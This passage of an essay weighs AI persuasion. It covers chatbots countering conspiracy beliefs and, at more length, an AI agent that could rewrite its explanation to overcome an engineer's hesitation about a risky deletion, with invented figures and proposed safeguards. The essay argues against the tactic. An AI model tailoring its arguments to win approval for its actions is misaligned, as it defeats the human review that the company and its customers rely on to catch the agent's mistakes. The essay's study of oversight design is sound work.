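It is less clear whether people judge the next claim better. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the chatbot about the first one had roughly half the odds of believing that someone would conceal the truth about the second. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* attributes the chatbot's effect partly to the way it encourages critical thinking and caution. But a similar follow-up after the Kirk killing was less conclusive. People could also believe in fewer conspiracies without getting better at telling real ones from false ones. A trial should include some real conspiracies, such as Watergate, to see whether the chatbot also makes people doubt those.

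Consent is simpler than in the doctor's case because the person is deciding what to believe and no patient is involved. Someone who asks a question has invited an answer, but not necessarily five rounds of argument, so the chatbot could give its answer and offer to go through the evidence. Some of the people with the firmest beliefs will decline. According to New Atlas, the researchers see getting people to engage willingly as the challenge, but I don't think a company should solve it by starting the argument uninvited.

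With these limits, the adjustment seems justified when the evidence clearly supports the chatbot's answer. If the evidence supported the user's theory, the chatbot would be using the same patient, personal replies to talk someone out of a true belief. If nobody knew the answer yet, as often happens just after an attack, the chatbot should say so and stop trying to change the person's mind.

### An engineer who must approve an agent's action

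An AI agent is a system that can take actions itself, such as running commands on a company's servers. The company may require an engineer to approve the riskier actions. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 40,000 files, which it describes as old backups, and the engineer hesitates. The agent could detect the hesitation and rewrite its explanation to address whatever seems to be bothering the engineer.

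This would defeat the review, though it would be reasonable if the only aim were to help the engineer understand the proposal. The company has put the engineer there for the occasions when the agent is wrong or is doing something nobody asked for, and it relies on the engineer's distrust to catch them. An explanation tuned to overcome that distrust will work on those occasions too.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are safe and 50 are unsafe. When the engineer sees a plain description of each action, they refuse 10% of the safe actions and 90% of the unsafe ones. When they see an explanation tuned to win approval, they refuse 2% of the safe actions and 40% of the unsafe ones.

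| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Plain description | Tuned explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 95 | 19 |
| Unsafe actions approved | 5 | 30 |

The tuned explanation prevents 76 needless refusals but lets through 25 more unsafe actions. It does more harm than good if an unsafe action is more than about three times as bad as a needless refusal. Deleting a customer's only copy of their records could easily be thousands of times as bad as a short delay.

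The more often an agent argues for an unsafe action, the more likely an engineer is to approve it. If each new version of the explanation has an independent 10% chance of getting the action approved, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five versions will succeed. An engineer's refusal should therefore stand until there is new evidence, even if the agent rewords its case well.

No experiment described here had engineers approving an agent's actions, so this case relies more on argument than the others, but the related evidence is worrying. Harvard Business School AI Institute points to research in which professionals tried to check a model's output and the AI could try to persuade them to accept its answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, and that accurate but misleading statements could threaten human oversight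 of AI. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong. Verification tools helped make them more sceptical.

A good argument for the tuned explanation is that needless refusals also do harm. In the example, the engineer refuses 140 actions with the plain description, about two thirds of them by mistake. One of those mistakes might delay an urgent security fix. Engineers who see too many harmless requests may also start approving everything out of habit, which would make the review useless. And the agent may know something important, for example that the company has already copied the 40,000 files elsewhere, and it should be allowed to say so.

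I think this reply shows that the agent should be able to give information but not tailor its case to the engineer. It can state what it wants to do, why, and what could go wrong, in a fixed format and before it knows how the engineer will react. The engineer can then ask factual questions. The company shouldn't train the agent on how often engineers approve its requests, or give it a record of which arguments have worked on a particular engineer.

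Evidence that the agent did not produce and can't alter should settle the remaining doubt. For the deletion, this could include:

- a list of the files and when anyone last used them, generated by ordinary software
- a rehearsal on a copy of the system, followed by tests that someone else wrote
- the opinion of a second engineer, or of a different AI model, who has seen the proposed command but not the agent's explanation
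- the company's own record of how similar deletions turned out

Suppose the engineer is 50% sure the deletion is safe, and that 95% of safe deletions pass the rehearsal but only 5% of unsafe ones do. A pass should make the engineer 95% sure. If the agent could write an equally convincing explanation whether or not the deletion was safe, reading it should leave the engineer at 50%.

Independent evidence has limits. A rehearsal can miss something that happens only on the real system, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. A good record on small deletions is weak evidence about a large one, particularly if the agent behaves differently when more is at stake. When the evidence leaves serious doubt about an irreversible action, the engineer should refuse and accept that some refusals will be needless.

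The company can reduce that downside without making any explanation more persuasive. It could let the agent carry out harmless, reversible actions without approval, as a hospital might let an AI decide the most clear-cut X-ray cases on its own. It could also have the agent move items to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, so mistakes would be easy to undo. Engineers would then have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

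The important figure in a trial of any new format is how many planted unsafe proposals the engineers approve. The engineers can't waive these protections by agreeing to a more persuasive agent, because the company and its customers also rely on the review.

An adaptive explanation would be acceptable if the engineer's approval weren't a safeguard. For instance, the agent might be working on a disposable copy with no access to anything else, with the engineer deciding only whether to use another hour of computing time. A wrong approval would do about as much harm as a wrong refusal, so preventing 76 wrong refusals would justify 25 wrong approvals. The explanation would still have to be honest, since the same engineer may be reviewing the agent's work on the real servers the next day.
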